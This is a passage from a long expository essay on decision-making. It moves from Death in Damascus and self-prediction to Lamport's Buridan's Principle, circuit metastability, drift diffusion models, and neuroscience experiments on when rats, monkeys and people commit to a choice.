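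Khan shows that the repair also doesn't carry over to Death in Damascus. Let x be the probability that Death is in Aleppo if the man stays, and y the probability that Death is there if he goes. Staying has an evidential score of 10x and going has one of 9 − 10y, so they tie when x + y = 0.9. Suppose the predictor is 99 per cent reliable, so x is 0.01 and y is 0.99. As the man reflects, the two probabilities approach each other. If they move at equal speed, their sum stays at 1 and both end at 0.5. Staying then scores 5 and going scores 4, so he becomes certain that he will stay, while a causal deliberator would remain undecided.

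The choice in Newcomb's problem depends on the difference between the two probabilities, which reflection reduces to zero, but the choice in Death in Damascus depends on their sum, which this kind of reflection doesn't change. If x and y had started with a sum of 0.8, the man would have become certain of going to Aleppo. Khan allows that the probabilities might approach each other in some other way. But then an evidential deliberator would agree with the causal one only if the two kinds of change happened at exactly the right relative speeds, and Eells's argument gives no reason to expect that.

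### Predicting one's own choice

All these models give the agent a credence about what she will do. Isaac Levi denied that she can rationally have one while she is still deliberating, a view known by the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction." Wolfgang Spohn similarly thought it absurd to assign subjective probabilities to what is under one's own control. One argument for the view is that bets can't reliably measure such credences. If someone offers the man a large prize for going to Aleppo, the prize gives him a reason to go, so his willingness to take the bet doesn't show how likely he already thought he was to go. But he may still have a credence, even if bets are a bad way to measure it.

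In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek raises several objections to Levi's view. A diner choosing between wines is uncertain about what she will order, and Hájek argues that probability is the best theory of uncertainty. She can at least judge that she is more likely to order red wine than red wine followed by port, and that both are more likely than a shot of petrol. In another example, someone is weighing offers from two universities when a dean adds 10,000 dollars to one of them. She would naturally think herself more likely to accept that offer, although she is still deliberating.

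Levi allowed people to have such credences before they start deliberating and after they finish. So the credence has to disappear and return, although nothing the agent has learned explains either change. This is awkward when someone deliberates on and off, as the woman with the job offer did for a week, with breaks for work and sleep. At lunch on Monday, while thinking about something else, she could have thought that she had a 70 per cent chance of accepting. If Levi is right, she had to give up that estimate whenever she returned to the question, and could have it again during each break.

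Hájek also points out that gaps in someone's credences about his own choices lead to gaps in his other credences. Someone choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq may be sure that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't have a credence about going there, he can't have one about her worrying either. The same applies in Damascus if the predictor is perfect. The man is sure that Death will be in Aleppo if and only if he goes there himself, so on Levi's view he would have no credence about where Death will be. Without that credence, he can't use causal decision theory to calculate the expected utility of either city.

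A different way to avoid the seesaw comes from Frank Ramsey. He held that a person's present choice gives her no evidence about any past event, though it may be evidence for other people. If so, leaning towards Aleppo gives the man no evidence about what Death wrote in the book weeks ago. This removes both the instability and the conflict over Newcomb's problem. But the man has been told that the book is nearly always right, and Ramsey's principle requires him to ignore this only in his own case. Huttegger makes the more modest claim that acts stop being evidence about the past only for agents who have taken into account everything that influences their choice.

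Richard Jeffrey spent decades trying to reconcile evidential decision theory with taking both boxes, but eventually concluded that Newcomb problems are not decisions. In his view, an agent who faces one has so much evidence linking her act to the contents of the box that she can't regard her choice as a cause of what happens. She therefore can't see herself as choosing freely, so a theory of choice doesn't have to cover her case.

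Joyce argues that an agent can have credences about her own acts and still be free. Her beliefs about what she is about to do are closely tied to the causes of her doing it. If she becomes convinced that she is about to take both boxes, that conviction is excellent evidence that she will, and it can outweigh any statistics about people like her. While she deliberates, she is free to believe what she likes about her immediate acts, so she can see the choice as hers. Newcomb's problem therefore remains a decision and, for Joyce, a counterexample to evidential theory.

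Joyce's reply concedes something to Levi, because if an agent can believe whatever she likes about her next act, her credence isn't an ordinary forecast constrained by the evidence she already has. The reply also applies only to acts that she can perform immediately. At midnight, the woman in the toxin puzzle can't make it true that she will drink the toxin the next afternoon just by being convinced of it, because she will have the whole morning to reconsider.

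## Can a physical system always choose by a deadline?

Several answers to Death in Damascus end with the man simply picking a city. He has to pick before Death's appointment the next day, and picking is a physical process that takes time. In *Buridan's Principle*, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport (2012) argues that no physical system can be guaranteed to make a discrete decision by a deadline if the decision is based on an input with a continuous range of values.

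A decision is discrete if its possible results are separate, like left and right. An input is continuous if it can take every value in some range, as a distance can. The time is bounded if one fixed limit covers every case. Nearly all decisions can still be quick, but whatever the deadline, the system will miss it for some inputs.

### The ass and the railway crossing

The principle takes its name from an old puzzle associated with the fourteenth-century philosopher Jean Buridan. A hungry ass stands midway between two identical bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to go to one rather than the other. Most philosophers now reply that it would be rational to go to either. Lamport asks instead whether the ass, as a physical mechanism, will reach a bale before it starves.

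One bale is at position 0 and the other is at position 1. The ass starts at position x between them, and its position after time t is Aₜ(x). An ass that starts at a bale stays there, so Aₜ(0) = 0 and Aₜ(1) = 1. Lamport assumes that Aₜ(x) is a continuous function of x, which means it never jumps as x changes smoothly. A continuous function that goes from 0 to 1 passes through every value in between. So from some starting position, the ass will be exactly halfway between the bales at time t, and from positions close enough to that one, it also won't have reached either bale. This holds for every t, including one long enough for the ass to starve.

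The proof doesn't establish how wide this range of positions is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each bale is 5 metres from the midpoint and that the ass's distance from the midpoint doubles every minute. If it starts a centimetre off centre, it reaches the hay in about nine minutes. To keep it hungry for ten days, someone would have to place it within about 10⁻⁴³³⁴ metres of the midpoint. Lamport thinks this is why nobody finds starved asses between bales of hay.

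A driver who stops at an unguarded railway crossing and then goes over when it seems safe can be killed by a few seconds of indecision. Suppose the train arrives at time 0 and the car reaches the stop sign at time x. If the car gets there ten minutes early, it is on the far side by time 0, and if it gets there after the train, it is on the near side at time 0. The car's position at time 0 is a continuous function of x, so for some arrival time it is in the middle of the track when the train comes. Because the track has width, a range of arrival times leads to a collision.

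Lamport expects such a driver to start to cross, hesitate, and perhaps switch several times between the brake and the accelerator. Nobody knows whether this has ever killed anyone. When a driver dies and investigators find no other explanation, they assume he didn't see the train or misjudged its speed. Lamport says only that the probability is very small, which could mean once in an eon or once a year.

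### Trying to get around the principle

The most common suggestion is a default rule, such as "if you can't decide whether it is safe, stop." But then the driver has to decide whether he can decide, and that question has borderline cases too. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Synchronization and metastability* (2009), a set of solutions for a computing course, gives the example of a judge who must answer yes or no within 60 seconds. He asks his clerk, and plans to say "yes" if the clerk hasn't answered after 55 seconds. If the clerk answers at almost exactly 55 seconds, the judge has to decide whether the answer came in time, and he may miss his own deadline. In a note on the history of *Buridan's Principle*, Lamport finds a similar flaw in a 2008 proposal to settle very close elections by tossing a coin, since someone would still have to decide whether the vote was close enough for a toss.

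Letting the device also report "I don't know" or "flip a coin" doesn't help either. Branicky (1993) points out in *Why You Can't Build an Arbiter* that the proof holds in this case too, because there are still gaps between the permitted answers.

Random noise doesn't guarantee a decision by the deadline. Nobody can balance a ball on a knife edge for long, because tiny vibrations knock it off. But if the ball lands on the edge at random, vibrations are as likely to keep it there as to make it fall. Noise therefore prevents anyone from starving the ass on purpose, but the ass can still starve by accident. *On the Glitch Phenomenon* (Lamport and Palais 2017, written in 1976) says that one proposed remedy may only make it impossible to predict which inputs cause the delay. Tossing a coin doesn't guarantee that the judge will decide in time either, since the coin might balance on its edge.

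A crossing gate makes an accident less likely but can't rule it out. If a driver hesitates as the gate comes down, the gate could hit the car's roof and slow the car down in front of the train.

Stopping first does work in some cases, because it removes the deadline. Suppose a driver is heading for a tree in the middle of the road and has to pass it on the left or the right. If he keeps up his speed, he will hit the tree on some approaches. But he can brake harder the more directly he is heading for it, so that he always stops before hitting it. He might then sit there for a long time, like the ass, but he won't crash. In MIT OpenCourseWare's solutions, a driver who hits the barrier at a fork pleads that nobody can decide in bounded time. According to the solutions, this defence fails because he could have stopped.

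Lamport shows that aeroplanes, which can't stop, can collide even though their pilots don't face a discrete choice. Suppose a pilot has to avoid a balloon and may pass it on any side, including above or below. In a large enough rectangle of starting positions, planes starting on the left edge pass to the left of the balloon, those starting on the top edge pass above it, and so on. The points at which these planes pass the balloon form a loop around it. As the rectangle shrinks to a single point, the loop also shrinks continuously to a point, so it must touch the balloon on the way. A plane starting from some position inside the rectangle therefore hits the balloon.

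In other cases, giving up discreteness is enough. Someone who can't choose between chocolate and vanilla ice cream can have half of each. Another way to meet a deadline is to decide in advance and ignore the input. A judge who always says "no" is never late. A driver who always waits for the train is never hit, but he has to wait even if he arrives an hour before it does.

### Is nature continuous?

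The proof depends on the assumption that a system's state at a fixed later time is a continuous function of its initial state. Many computer designers rejected the argument for circuits when they first heard it. Lamport and Palais encountered the objection that continuity doesn't apply to a flip-flop, a circuit that stores a 0 or a 1, because it has only separate stable states.

They answer that the final state may jump as the starting position varies, although the state at any given time doesn't. The ass eventually reaches the left bale if it starts to the left of the midpoint, and the right bale if it starts to the right. If we graph its position after one minute against its starting position, the curve rises gently from left to right. After ten minutes, the curve is much steeper around the midpoint but still unbroken, and a break appears only if the ass has unlimited time.

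A system that obeys ordinary differential equations behaves continuously if the equations are Lipschitz continuous, which roughly means that neighbouring states can't change at wildly different rates. Branicky uses this condition to show that the difference between two runs of a device can grow by at most a factor of e^(Lt) in time t, where L measures how strongly the device amplifies differences. So if two signals arrive ε seconds apart, even the best device needs time proportional to ln(1/ε) to tell which came first. This time rises slowly as ε shrinks, but it has no upper limit.

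Branicky also warns that a theorist has to prove continuity rather than assume it. Some reasonable models combine continuous quantities with discrete switches, and some of these allow a device that always chooses by the deadline, because the jump is part of the model. Lamport knows of no similarly general proof for systems that obey partial differential equations, which describe fields and fluids. *A new explanation of the glitch phenomenon* (Anderson and Gouda, 1991) reaches the impossibility result for circuits without assuming continuity.

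A device that chooses by measuring an electron's spin could still fail to choose by a deadline. Quantum mechanics seems to offer a real jump, because the measurement always gives one of two results, up or down, however ambiguous the input is. Lamport imagines a device in which the input controls a magnet that sets an electron's spin, and a second magnet deflects the electron up into one detector or down into another. To get an answer by a deadline, someone has to release the electron from a limited region. By Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, its momentum then has no upper limit, so it has some chance of passing the second magnet too fast to be deflected much and flying between the detectors.

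Lamport concedes that this covers only one device and that he has no general argument. Later work on the device's physics supports his analysis. If the principle holds everywhere, any measurement that must finish by a deadline and could give a value near 0 or near 1 could also give a value near one half. This is plausible, but nobody has proved it for every possible measurement, so the quantum escape is the least settled of the proposed escapes.

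No experiment could establish the principle directly. A device that hasn't decided after a week might still always decide within a year. Lamport compares this with Kepler's law that planets move in ellipses, which no measurement of finite precision can confirm exactly. But engineers can test the practical prediction that a few decisions will take far longer than usual. With the right test circuit, they can make a device that normally decides within a microsecond take milliseconds.

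### Circuits that hesitate

Engineers call a device that makes a discrete decision from a continuous input an arbiter. Computers need arbiters to deal with signals from outside. When a device such as a keyboard needs a response, it sets a flag, which the processor checks at each instruction. It hardly matters whether the processor responds to the flag now or one instruction later. But the flag can change just as the processor checks it. If 0 volts stands for 0 and 5 volts for 1, the processor may then be left with a signal at 2.5 volts, which some circuits will read as a 0 and others as a 1.

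This in-between condition is called metastability. A simple storage circuit is a loop of two inverters, each of which turns a high voltage into a low one and vice versa. The loop is stable when one side is high and the other low, but it can also balance with both sides at an intermediate voltage, like a ball at the top of a hill. *Metastability*, a draft textbook chapter, simulates such a ball starting 10⁻¹³ metres from the top. The ball appears to stay still for about ten seconds before it rolls down.

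Ginosar (2011), in *Metastability and Synchronizers*, derives how long the circuit takes to settle. Near the balance point, the difference V between the two voltages grows exponentially from its starting value V₀:

V(t) = V₀ × exp(t/τ)

The constant τ is the time the difference takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. Growing from V₀ to a readable difference V₁ therefore takes τ × ln(V₁/V₀). If τ is 50 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), each tenfold reduction in V₀ adds 115 picoseconds. Because V₀ can be arbitrarily small, the wait has no upper limit.

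Engineers can still work out how often a circuit will fail. Suppose that the input changes f₂ times a second, at moments unrelated to the ticks of a clock that runs at f₁ ticks a second. A change causes metastability only if it falls within a short window of length T around a tick, which has a probability of T × f₁. The circuit therefore becomes metastable T × f₁ × f₂ times a second. The probability that it is still undecided after a further time t is exp(−t/τ). Multiplying these gives the failure rate, and turning the result upside down gives the mean time between failures:

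MTBF = exp(t/τ) / (T × f₁ × f₂)

Suppose τ and T are both 50 picoseconds, the input changes 100 million times a second, and the clock ticks a billion times a second (1 gigahertz). The circuit then becomes metastable 5 million times a second.

| Time allowed for settling | Mean time between failures |
|---|---|
| 0.5 nanoseconds | 4 milliseconds |
| 1 nanosecond | 97 seconds |
| 2 nanoseconds | about 1,500 years |
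| 3 nanoseconds | about 700 billion years |

Each extra nanosecond makes failures almost 500 million times rarer, but no finite wait makes them impossible. Engineers usually get the extra time by using a synchroniser, which is two or more flip-flops connected in a row, each reading the one before it a clock tick later.

The failure rate is very sensitive to τ. For a fast modern chip, Ginosar estimates a τ of 10 picoseconds and a T of 20 picoseconds, so waiting a nanosecond gives one failure every 4 × 10²⁹ years. At high temperature and low voltage, τ might be 100 picoseconds and T 200 picoseconds. Even if the input then changes only a thousand times a second, a synchronizer with two flip-flops would fail every minute or two. One with three would fail about once a month, and one with four at most about once in a thousand years.

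Designers knew about the problem in the 1950s, forgot it and later rediscovered it. In Washington University in St. Louis' *Metastability Lecture*, Charles Molnar recalls first encountering the problem in 1963 while designing a laboratory computer. According to Lamport's note, Molnar described a reviewer who rejected an early paper because he was an expert and had never heard of the problem. Lamport thinks the problem probably caused some computers of the time to fail once or twice a week.

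A machine can be seriously damaged when two of its parts resolve the same signal differently. Ginosar describes a spacecraft whose designers sent one signal through two synchronisers in parallel. During tests before launch, one synchroniser settled on 1 and the other on 0. The spacecraft then switched on too many units at once, which destroyed its power supply.

Sources disagree about whether an arbiter with unlimited time can be perfect. MIT OpenCourseWare's solutions say that it can, while Mendler and Stroup argue in *Newtonian Arbiters Cannot be Proven Correct* that it can't. They consider an arbiter that shares a connection between two processors. It has to accept requests at any time, eventually grant one, let the winner keep the connection for any length of time, and never grant both at once. They prove that no continuous device can do all of this for every pair of requests. The two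 positions are still close, because a device might fail only for inputs with probability zero, such as an ass at the exact midpoint. Mendler and Stroup suspect that this is true of one widely used design, at least for the requirement that it eventually grant a request.

### People who run out of time

If people are continuous systems too, some of their failures to act may be nobody's fault. Suppose a lifeguard has ten seconds to choose between two drowning swimmers and is still undecided when the time is up. If she had swum to one of them, she would have finished choosing, and others could ask whether she chose well. But she did nothing, and no training could have guaranteed that she would choose in time. People may therefore have an excuse for failing to act that they can't have for acting.

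A critic can say that leaving both swimmers was still wrong, even if the lifeguard isn't to blame for it. The excuse will also rarely be convincing. We can't tell from the principle how often such cases occur, and people who hesitate are often frightened or badly prepared.

Weakness of will raises a similar issue. On the usual account, a weak-willed person is irrational because they judge one thing to be best and do another. If the woman with the job offer judges on Tuesday that she should accept and then lets Friday's deadline pass, she looks weak-willed. But she may still have been making up her mind, in one of the rare cases where this takes much longer than usual. She would then have missed the deadline without any mistake in her reasoning.

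Deadlines pose a problem for decision theory because credences are continuous and options usually aren't. In the woman's table, accepting is better if her credence that the firm will prosper is above 0.5, and declining is better if it is below. If she is a continuous system that usually follows this rule, then for any deadline there are some credences from which she won't reach an answer in time. In some psychologists' models of how people accumulate evidence, decision times similarly grow without limit as the evidence approaches an even balance. Decision theory can still define the best option for each credence. But if people are obliged to do only what they are able to do, they can't be obliged always to choose that option by the deadline.

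This matters little to the woman, because at a credence of 0.501 accepting scores 60.08 and declining scores 60, and if she says nothing she keeps her old job anyway. It matters more to the driver at the crossing, who would be safe on either side of the track but not on it.

### Where digital steps come from

Processors can take billions of discrete steps a second on a fixed schedule without contradicting the principle, because most of these steps don't start from a continuous input. Designers leave a wide gap between the voltages that count as 0 and those that count as 1, and they time the circuits so that none reads a voltage that is still crossing the gap.

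The same method can work between two clocks if both run off the same source. Suppose one ticks every 4 nanoseconds and the other every 5. The time between a tick of one and a tick of the other is always a whole number of nanoseconds, so delaying one clock by half a nanosecond keeps them from ticking together. When the clocks are independent, the time between their ticks can take any value, so no fixed delay is safe. Electronic Design's *Clock Domain Crossing and Synchronizers (Part 1)* (2026) still describes metastability as unavoidable when signals pass between clocks.

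Digital steps are therefore approximations that engineers build from continuous changes. They can be extremely accurate, since Mendler and Stroup accept that designers can bring the failure rate as close to zero as they like. A model that treats a decision as a single step can be just as accurate if the system has plenty of time to settle before anything depends on the result.

While the circuit is settling, however, it has no obvious moment of decision. Engineers count it as settled once the voltage difference passes a threshold that is partly their choice. With τ at 50 picoseconds, the difference takes 230 picoseconds to grow from 1 millivolt to 100, so choosing the higher threshold puts the decision that much later. The output doesn't reliably show when the loop settles either. Ginosar explains that the stages after the loop usually turn an in-between voltage into a clean 0 or 1, which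 may then switch when the loop settles.

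## Do brains commit to a choice at an identifiable instant?

An engineer can say when a circuit has settled only after picking a voltage threshold. Psychologists who study quick decisions in people and animals also use a threshold. In their drift diffusion model, which dates to Roger Ratcliff's work in 1978, noisy evidence about two options accumulates until it reaches a bound. *Knowing When to Move* (2026), which applies such models to people in traffic, defines the bound as the level of evidence needed to commit to a response.

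A typical experiment shows someone a cloud of moving dots. Some drift together to the left or the right while the rest move at random, and the person has to say which way the dots are drifting. The decision variable z starts at 0. It rises with evidence for "right" and falls with evidence for "left". In each short time Δt, it changes like this:

z(t + Δt) = z(t) + v × Δt + σ × √Δt × ε

The drift rate v measures how strongly the dots favour "right", σ is the size of the noise, and ε is a fresh random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The person answers "right" if z reaches B first and "left" if it reaches −B first. On average, this takes:

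mean decision time = (B/v) × tanh(vB/σ²)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is almost equal to its argument when the argument is small and levels off at 1 when it is large. If the dots drift right, the probability of a correct answer is 1/(1 + exp(−2vB/σ²)). With σ at 1 and time in seconds, the model gives these results:

| Drift rate v | Bound B | Correct answers | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
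| 0 | 1 | 50% (guessing) | 1.00 s |
| 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 s |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 s |
| 2 | 1 | 98% | 0.48 s |
| 1 | 2 | 98% | 1.93 s |

Weaker evidence makes people slower and less accurate. A more cautious person can set a higher bound, as in the bottom row, and make fewer mistakes by taking longer. The time an experimenter measures also includes seeing the dots and moving the hand. *Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments* (2025) adds a "non-decision time" to cover these steps, as other models do. Modellers therefore usually assume that deciding ends before the movement starts.

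Without noise, z would take B/v seconds to reach the bound, and this time would grow without limit as the evidence approached an even balance. Noise keeps the average time at or below B²/σ², which is one second in the first four rows. But single trials have no upper time limit, as one would expect from Buridan's principle. When v is 0 and B is 1, about one trial in 375 lasts longer than five seconds, and about one in 180,000 longer than ten.

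Unlike Skyrms's rule for deliberation, the drift diffusion model includes commitment, because once z reaches the bound, further evidence no longer affects the choice. But modellers put this in by assumption. A real brain might pass smoothly through any bound they chose, with evidence continuing to affect the choice as before.

Experimenters can't easily see when an animal commits to a choice, so they often let it respond as soon as it is ready and treat the time of the movement as the time of the decision. In early experiments on monkeys, they instead fixed how long the animals watched the dots. *Neural correlates and neural computations in posterior parietal cortex during perceptual decision-making* points out that this made it unclear when the monkeys decided, and that on most trials they had probably decided well before the dots disappeared.

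### When the clicks stop counting

Luo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*, tried to find the moment of commitment in the brains of 12 rats. In each trial, a rat kept its nose in a central port for 1.5 seconds. During this time, loudspeakers on its left and right played randomly timed clicks, about 40 a second in all, for between 0.2 and 1 second. The average ratio of clicks between the two sides ranged from 39:1 in the easiest trials to 26:14 in the hardest. When the clicks ended, the rat could turn to one side, and it got water if that side had played more clicks.

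Meanwhile, probes recorded hundreds of neurons at a time in six connected regions of the frontal cortex and the striatum, a deeper structure involved in selecting actions. Luo and colleagues then trained a neural network to find a simple set of equations that could account for the neurons' activity. The random timing of the clicks helped, because activity just after a click showed how the input affected the system, and activity in the gaps showed what the system did on its own.

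Two numbers were enough to describe the state of the system at any moment. At first, the clicks drove most of the changes in this state. Later, they had little effect, and the state kept moving on its own in a new direction, roughly at right angles to the old one. This self-driven movement was weak near the starting point and grew stronger further away, like a ball that rolls slowly off a hilltop and then speeds up.

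Luo and colleagues proposed that the rat commits when the system shifts from being driven by clicks to driving itself. To date this shift in single trials, they built a simpler model in which a decision variable follows the drift diffusion model until it reaches a bound. The variable then freezes, and every neuron can change how strongly it responds to it. They dated commitment to the 10-millisecond step at which the model's estimated probability that the variable had reached a bound rose above 0.8.

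A time of commitment was detectable in 34.7 per cent of trials. These times varied widely and were not tied to the start of the clicks, the end of the clicks or the start of the rat's turn. Some came a second or more before the rat moved. Commitment also differed from the start of planning. Rats often began to prepare a turn before the first click, because of what had happened in earlier trials, but the clicks could still change their choice.

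Because the clicks were random, Luo and colleagues could test for commitment by comparing thousands of trials and measuring how far an extra click on one side shifted the rat's choice. They could not check any single trial directly, since that would mean rerunning it with different clicks. They used the 9,397 trials, out of 55,057, in which clicks played for at least 0.2 seconds both before and after the estimated time of commitment. The clicks' influence on the choice dropped to zero right after that time.

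This drop disappears if the trials are lined up by when the clicks started. The influence of the clicks then follows a smooth curve, because the rats committed at different times on different trials.

The test isn't fully independent, because Luo and colleagues estimated each time of commitment from the clicks and the rat's choice as well as the neural recordings. If the late clicks in a trial favoured the side that the rat rejected, the model would tend to estimate an early commitment. This bias could make late clicks seem to matter less than they did. It probably doesn't explain the whole result, since the neural recordings made the estimates far more precise than clicks and choices alone could. The original neural network had also detected the shift without using the rats' choices.

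The remaining 65 per cent of trials are harder to interpret. In some, the rat may have run out of time before committing. In the simpler model, a rat whose decision variable hasn't reached a bound when the clicks end goes to whichever side is ahead, so it makes a choice without having committed while listening. This fits the findings that rats were less accurate in trials without a detected commitment and that detection was more common when the evidence was strong.

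In other trials, a rat may have committed without the recordings showing it, because only about a tenth of the neurons in a typical session distinguished left from right choices reliably enough to be useful. Rats may also sometimes settle on a side gradually, with no sharp shift to detect. Luo and colleagues found commitment in a smaller share of trials than their own model predicted, so running out of time, as the model describes it, may not be the whole explanation.

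Even in trials where a commitment was detected, treating it as instantaneous is an idealisation. In the simpler model, every neuron switches in a single step, whereas the neural network's equations describe a rapid but continuous change. As with the circuit, the exact time of commitment depends on a threshold. Luo and colleagues chose a probability of 0.8, but they report similar results with other values.

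### Do neurons ramp or step?

The lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is a brain region involved in eye movements. While a monkey judges which way dots are drifting, the average firing rate of its LIP neurons climbs steadily, and it climbs faster when the motion is stronger. Just before the monkey looks at its chosen target, the rate reaches about the same level however strong the motion is. This looks very much like evidence accumulating to a bound.

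A ramp in a neuron's average firing rate across trials can hide sudden jumps in single trials, as *Cause for pause* (2016) explains. Suppose a neuron jumps from 20 spikes a second to 40 once in each of ten trials, after 100 milliseconds in the first trial, 200 in the second, and so on up to 1,000. The average then rises by 2 spikes a second every 100 milliseconds, which looks like a ramp. In that case, the neuron's activity may reflect the result of the decision rather than the weighing of evidence.

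In 2015 Kenneth Latimer and others statistically compared the stepping and accumulation models, one neuron at a time, and the results favored steps. Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps"*, objected that this result rested on unsupported assumptions about when the monkeys were accumulating evidence, and argued that accumulation models explain the existing data better. Latimer, Yates and colleagues, in *Response to Comment on "single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex"*, replied that the critics were disputing extrapolations the original report had never made.

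Better statistics haven't settled whether neural activity steps or ramps before a choice. *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons* used a more realistic model of how neurons fire and still found that more neurons fitted steps than ramps. *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements* found that dopamine signals fitted a ramp best in about half of single trials and a step in the other half, though it favours ramps on other evidence. It also mentions a suggestion that such methods can give opposite answers about artificial data, depending on how researchers sample the data.

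The instant of commitment is hard to identify partly because a single neuron fires too irregularly to reveal much in one trial. *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision* avoids this problem by combining the activity of many LIP neurons recorded at once. On single trials, the combined signal behaves much like the decision variable in the drift diffusion model.

Luo and colleagues' model allows for both ramps and steps. Each neuron has one weight before commitment and another after it, and its firing rate depends on the current weight multiplied by the decision variable. If the bound is at 1 and we ignore background activity, a neuron with weights of 10 and 10 ramps up to 10 and stays there. A neuron with weights of 0 and 10 stays at 0 until commitment and then jumps to 10. One with weights of 10 and 0 ramps up to 10 and then drops to 0.

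In the sessions with the most reliable estimates, 1,529 neurons were more involved in accumulating evidence, 414 in commitment, and 1,116 were about equally involved in both. A researcher recording one neuron at a time could therefore find ramps or steps in the same animal, depending on the neuron.

This explains how ramping and stepping could both come from one process, but it doesn't settle what LIP neurons in monkeys do, since Luo and colleagues recorded other regions in rats. The pattern may also differ between brain regions. In monkeys' premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements, *The dynamics and geometry of choice in premotor cortex* found activity that fit neither ramping nor stepping models. There too, the differences between neurons came mostly from how each responded to one shared decision variable.

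### Changing course after setting off

People sometimes start moving before they have committed to a choice, whereas Luo and colleagues' rats could commit a second before moving. Resulaj, Kiani and colleagues (2009) asked people to judge which way dots were moving and answer by moving a hand to a target on the left or right. The dots vanished as soon as the hand left its starting position. Most hands went straight to a target, but some set off towards one and then swerved to the other.

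People who changed their minds had seen nothing new since they started moving, so it is puzzling that they didn't use the same information to make a better choice beforehand. Burk, Ingram and colleagues (2014), in *Motor Effort Alters Changes of Mind in Sensorimotor Decision Making*, explain that the brain takes time to process what the eyes see and to prepare a movement. If these delays add up to 0.3 seconds, the last 0.3 seconds of dots haven't yet influenced the choice when the hand starts moving. If those dots favour the other side strongly enough, the decision variable falls back to a second bound, the "change-of-mind bound", and the hand turns round.

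On this explanation, reaching the first bound starts the movement but doesn't commit the person, because evidence can still change the choice. *A Hierarchical Attractor Network Model of perceptual versus intentional decision updates* reports that, in one task, people reversed their judgement of how dots were moving in 7.64 per cent of difficult trials and 1.28 per cent of easy ones. About 61 per cent of the reversals in difficult trials corrected a mistake.

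Late-arriving evidence doesn't explain every change of mind. In *Changes-of-mind in the absence of new post-decision evidence*, Atiya, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2020) found them even when no new evidence was available after the first decision. Most followed an unusually slow initial response, which suggested a different mechanism.

In *Optimal Decision Making for Temporally Extended Actions*, Medina (2019) had people choose between two distant targets by crossing an arena, instead of pressing one of the usual two buttons, while a sound kept shifting between left and right. When the choice was hard, people wandered between the targets, roughly following the sound. Medina built an artificial agent that behaves similarly by weighing the reward for a correct answer against penalties for moving and waiting. The agent turns round when its belief about the correct target crosses a reversible bound,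 and commits only when that belief crosses an irreversible one.

The agent's bounds depend on what it loses by moving and by waiting, so no fixed amount of evidence marks commitment. An agent with a long way to walk back may need stronger evidence to change direction than one that has just set off. The start of a movement is therefore a poor guide to when commitment happens, whether or not people can cancel movements they start unprompted.

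### Deciding while running

So far, experimenters have chosen the options in advance. Cisek and Pastor-Bernier (2014), in *On the challenges and mechanisms of embodied decisions*, think this makes deciding look more separate from acting than it usually is. A shopper comparing two brands of peanut butter can decide which is better and then reach for it. But brains evolved largely to make "embodied decisions", which are choices between actions during ongoing activity, such as which way to run from a predator.

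One example is a mouse running towards an obstacle. From a distance, its possible paths average out to one path straight ahead. As the mouse gets closer, the obstacle starts to matter, but straight ahead is still a good direction. Closer still, the average of the possible paths leads into the obstacle, so the mouse must go left or right. When it set off, "left" and "right" weren't yet separate options. A decision theorist who listed the mouse's options at the start would have had to revise the list, and the value of each option, as the mouse ran.

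Cisek and Pastor-Bernier conclude that the distinction between thinking about a choice and carrying it out doesn't apply to behaviour like that of a mouse choosing a side as it runs. But they accept that the mouse reaches a point where it has to decide. In the mathematical description they favour, the mouse starts with one attractor, a state it tends to move towards, which then splits into two. They object to the idea that deciding ends before acting begins, and this allows for the mouse becoming committed to one side at some point during its run.

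Lepora and Pezzulo (2015), in *Embodied Choice*, add that acting can influence the choice. One of their examples is a lion choosing between two gazelles. Suppose, for simplicity, that the gazelles stand still, 60 metres apart and each 50 metres from the lion. After running 25 metres towards the left gazelle, the lion is 25 metres from it and about 49 metres from the other. The gazelles were equally far away at the start, but switching now would mean running about 24 metres farther than continuing, so the lion needs a better reason to switch.

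Lepora and Pezzulo call this a commitment effect. The reluctance to switch grows rather than appearing at a single point, so commitment is a matter of degree, like irrevocability in Howard's definition. The lion is fully committed only once no evidence it could still get would make switching worthwhile.

"Embodied Choice" (Lepora and Pezzulo, 2015) tests whether a movement can influence a decision that is still being made. It simulates someone moving a computer mouse to one of two targets, using drift diffusion models, in which a decision variable accumulates noisy evidence about which target is correct. In the serial model, the cursor stays still until the decision variable reaches a bound, then moves straight to the chosen target. In the parallel model, the cursor can set off earlier and change direction as evidence comes in. The embodied choice model adds feedback from the movement to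 the decision, so a target becomes harder to abandon as the cursor gets closer to it.

The serial model had a worse trade-off between speed and accuracy than the parallel one. Only the embodied model could trade enough accuracy for speed to reach the quickest decisions. Embodied models also better explained the paths people's cursors took in a word task. The simulations use very simple movements. They show that feedback from action to choice would be useful and that it fits some human behaviour, but they don't identify it in the brain.

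*Changes of Mind after Movement Onset* gives more direct evidence that the body affects decisions. Cos, Pezzulo and Cisek (2021) mechanically disturbed people's arms as they reached for a target that offered different rewards at different places. The disturbance could change which option people chose, depending on the state of their motor system. This suggests that deciding does not always end before movement begins.

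### A brain without a decider

In *Sensorimotor Mechanisms of Decisions and Actions* (2025), published in the *Journal of Cognitive Neuroscience* in 2026, Tom James, a cognitive neuroscientist at Indiana University, argues that the brain has no distinct decision process. He thinks that sensory and motor processes, which constantly influence each other, are enough to select actions. He therefore rejects what critics call the "sandwich" model of the mind, in which thinking comes between sensing and acting.

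Part of James's case is that decisions don't cause actions. He defines a decision as a private mental phenomenon and holds that it isn't physical, so it can't cause a physical movement. He compares it to an object's centre of gravity, which never pushes anything and can be moved only by moving part of the object. In his view, activity in neurons causes both the decision and the action, which is why they occur together. Likewise, when someone steps on a sharp object, her nerves cause both the pain and the scream, though she may think the pain made her scream.

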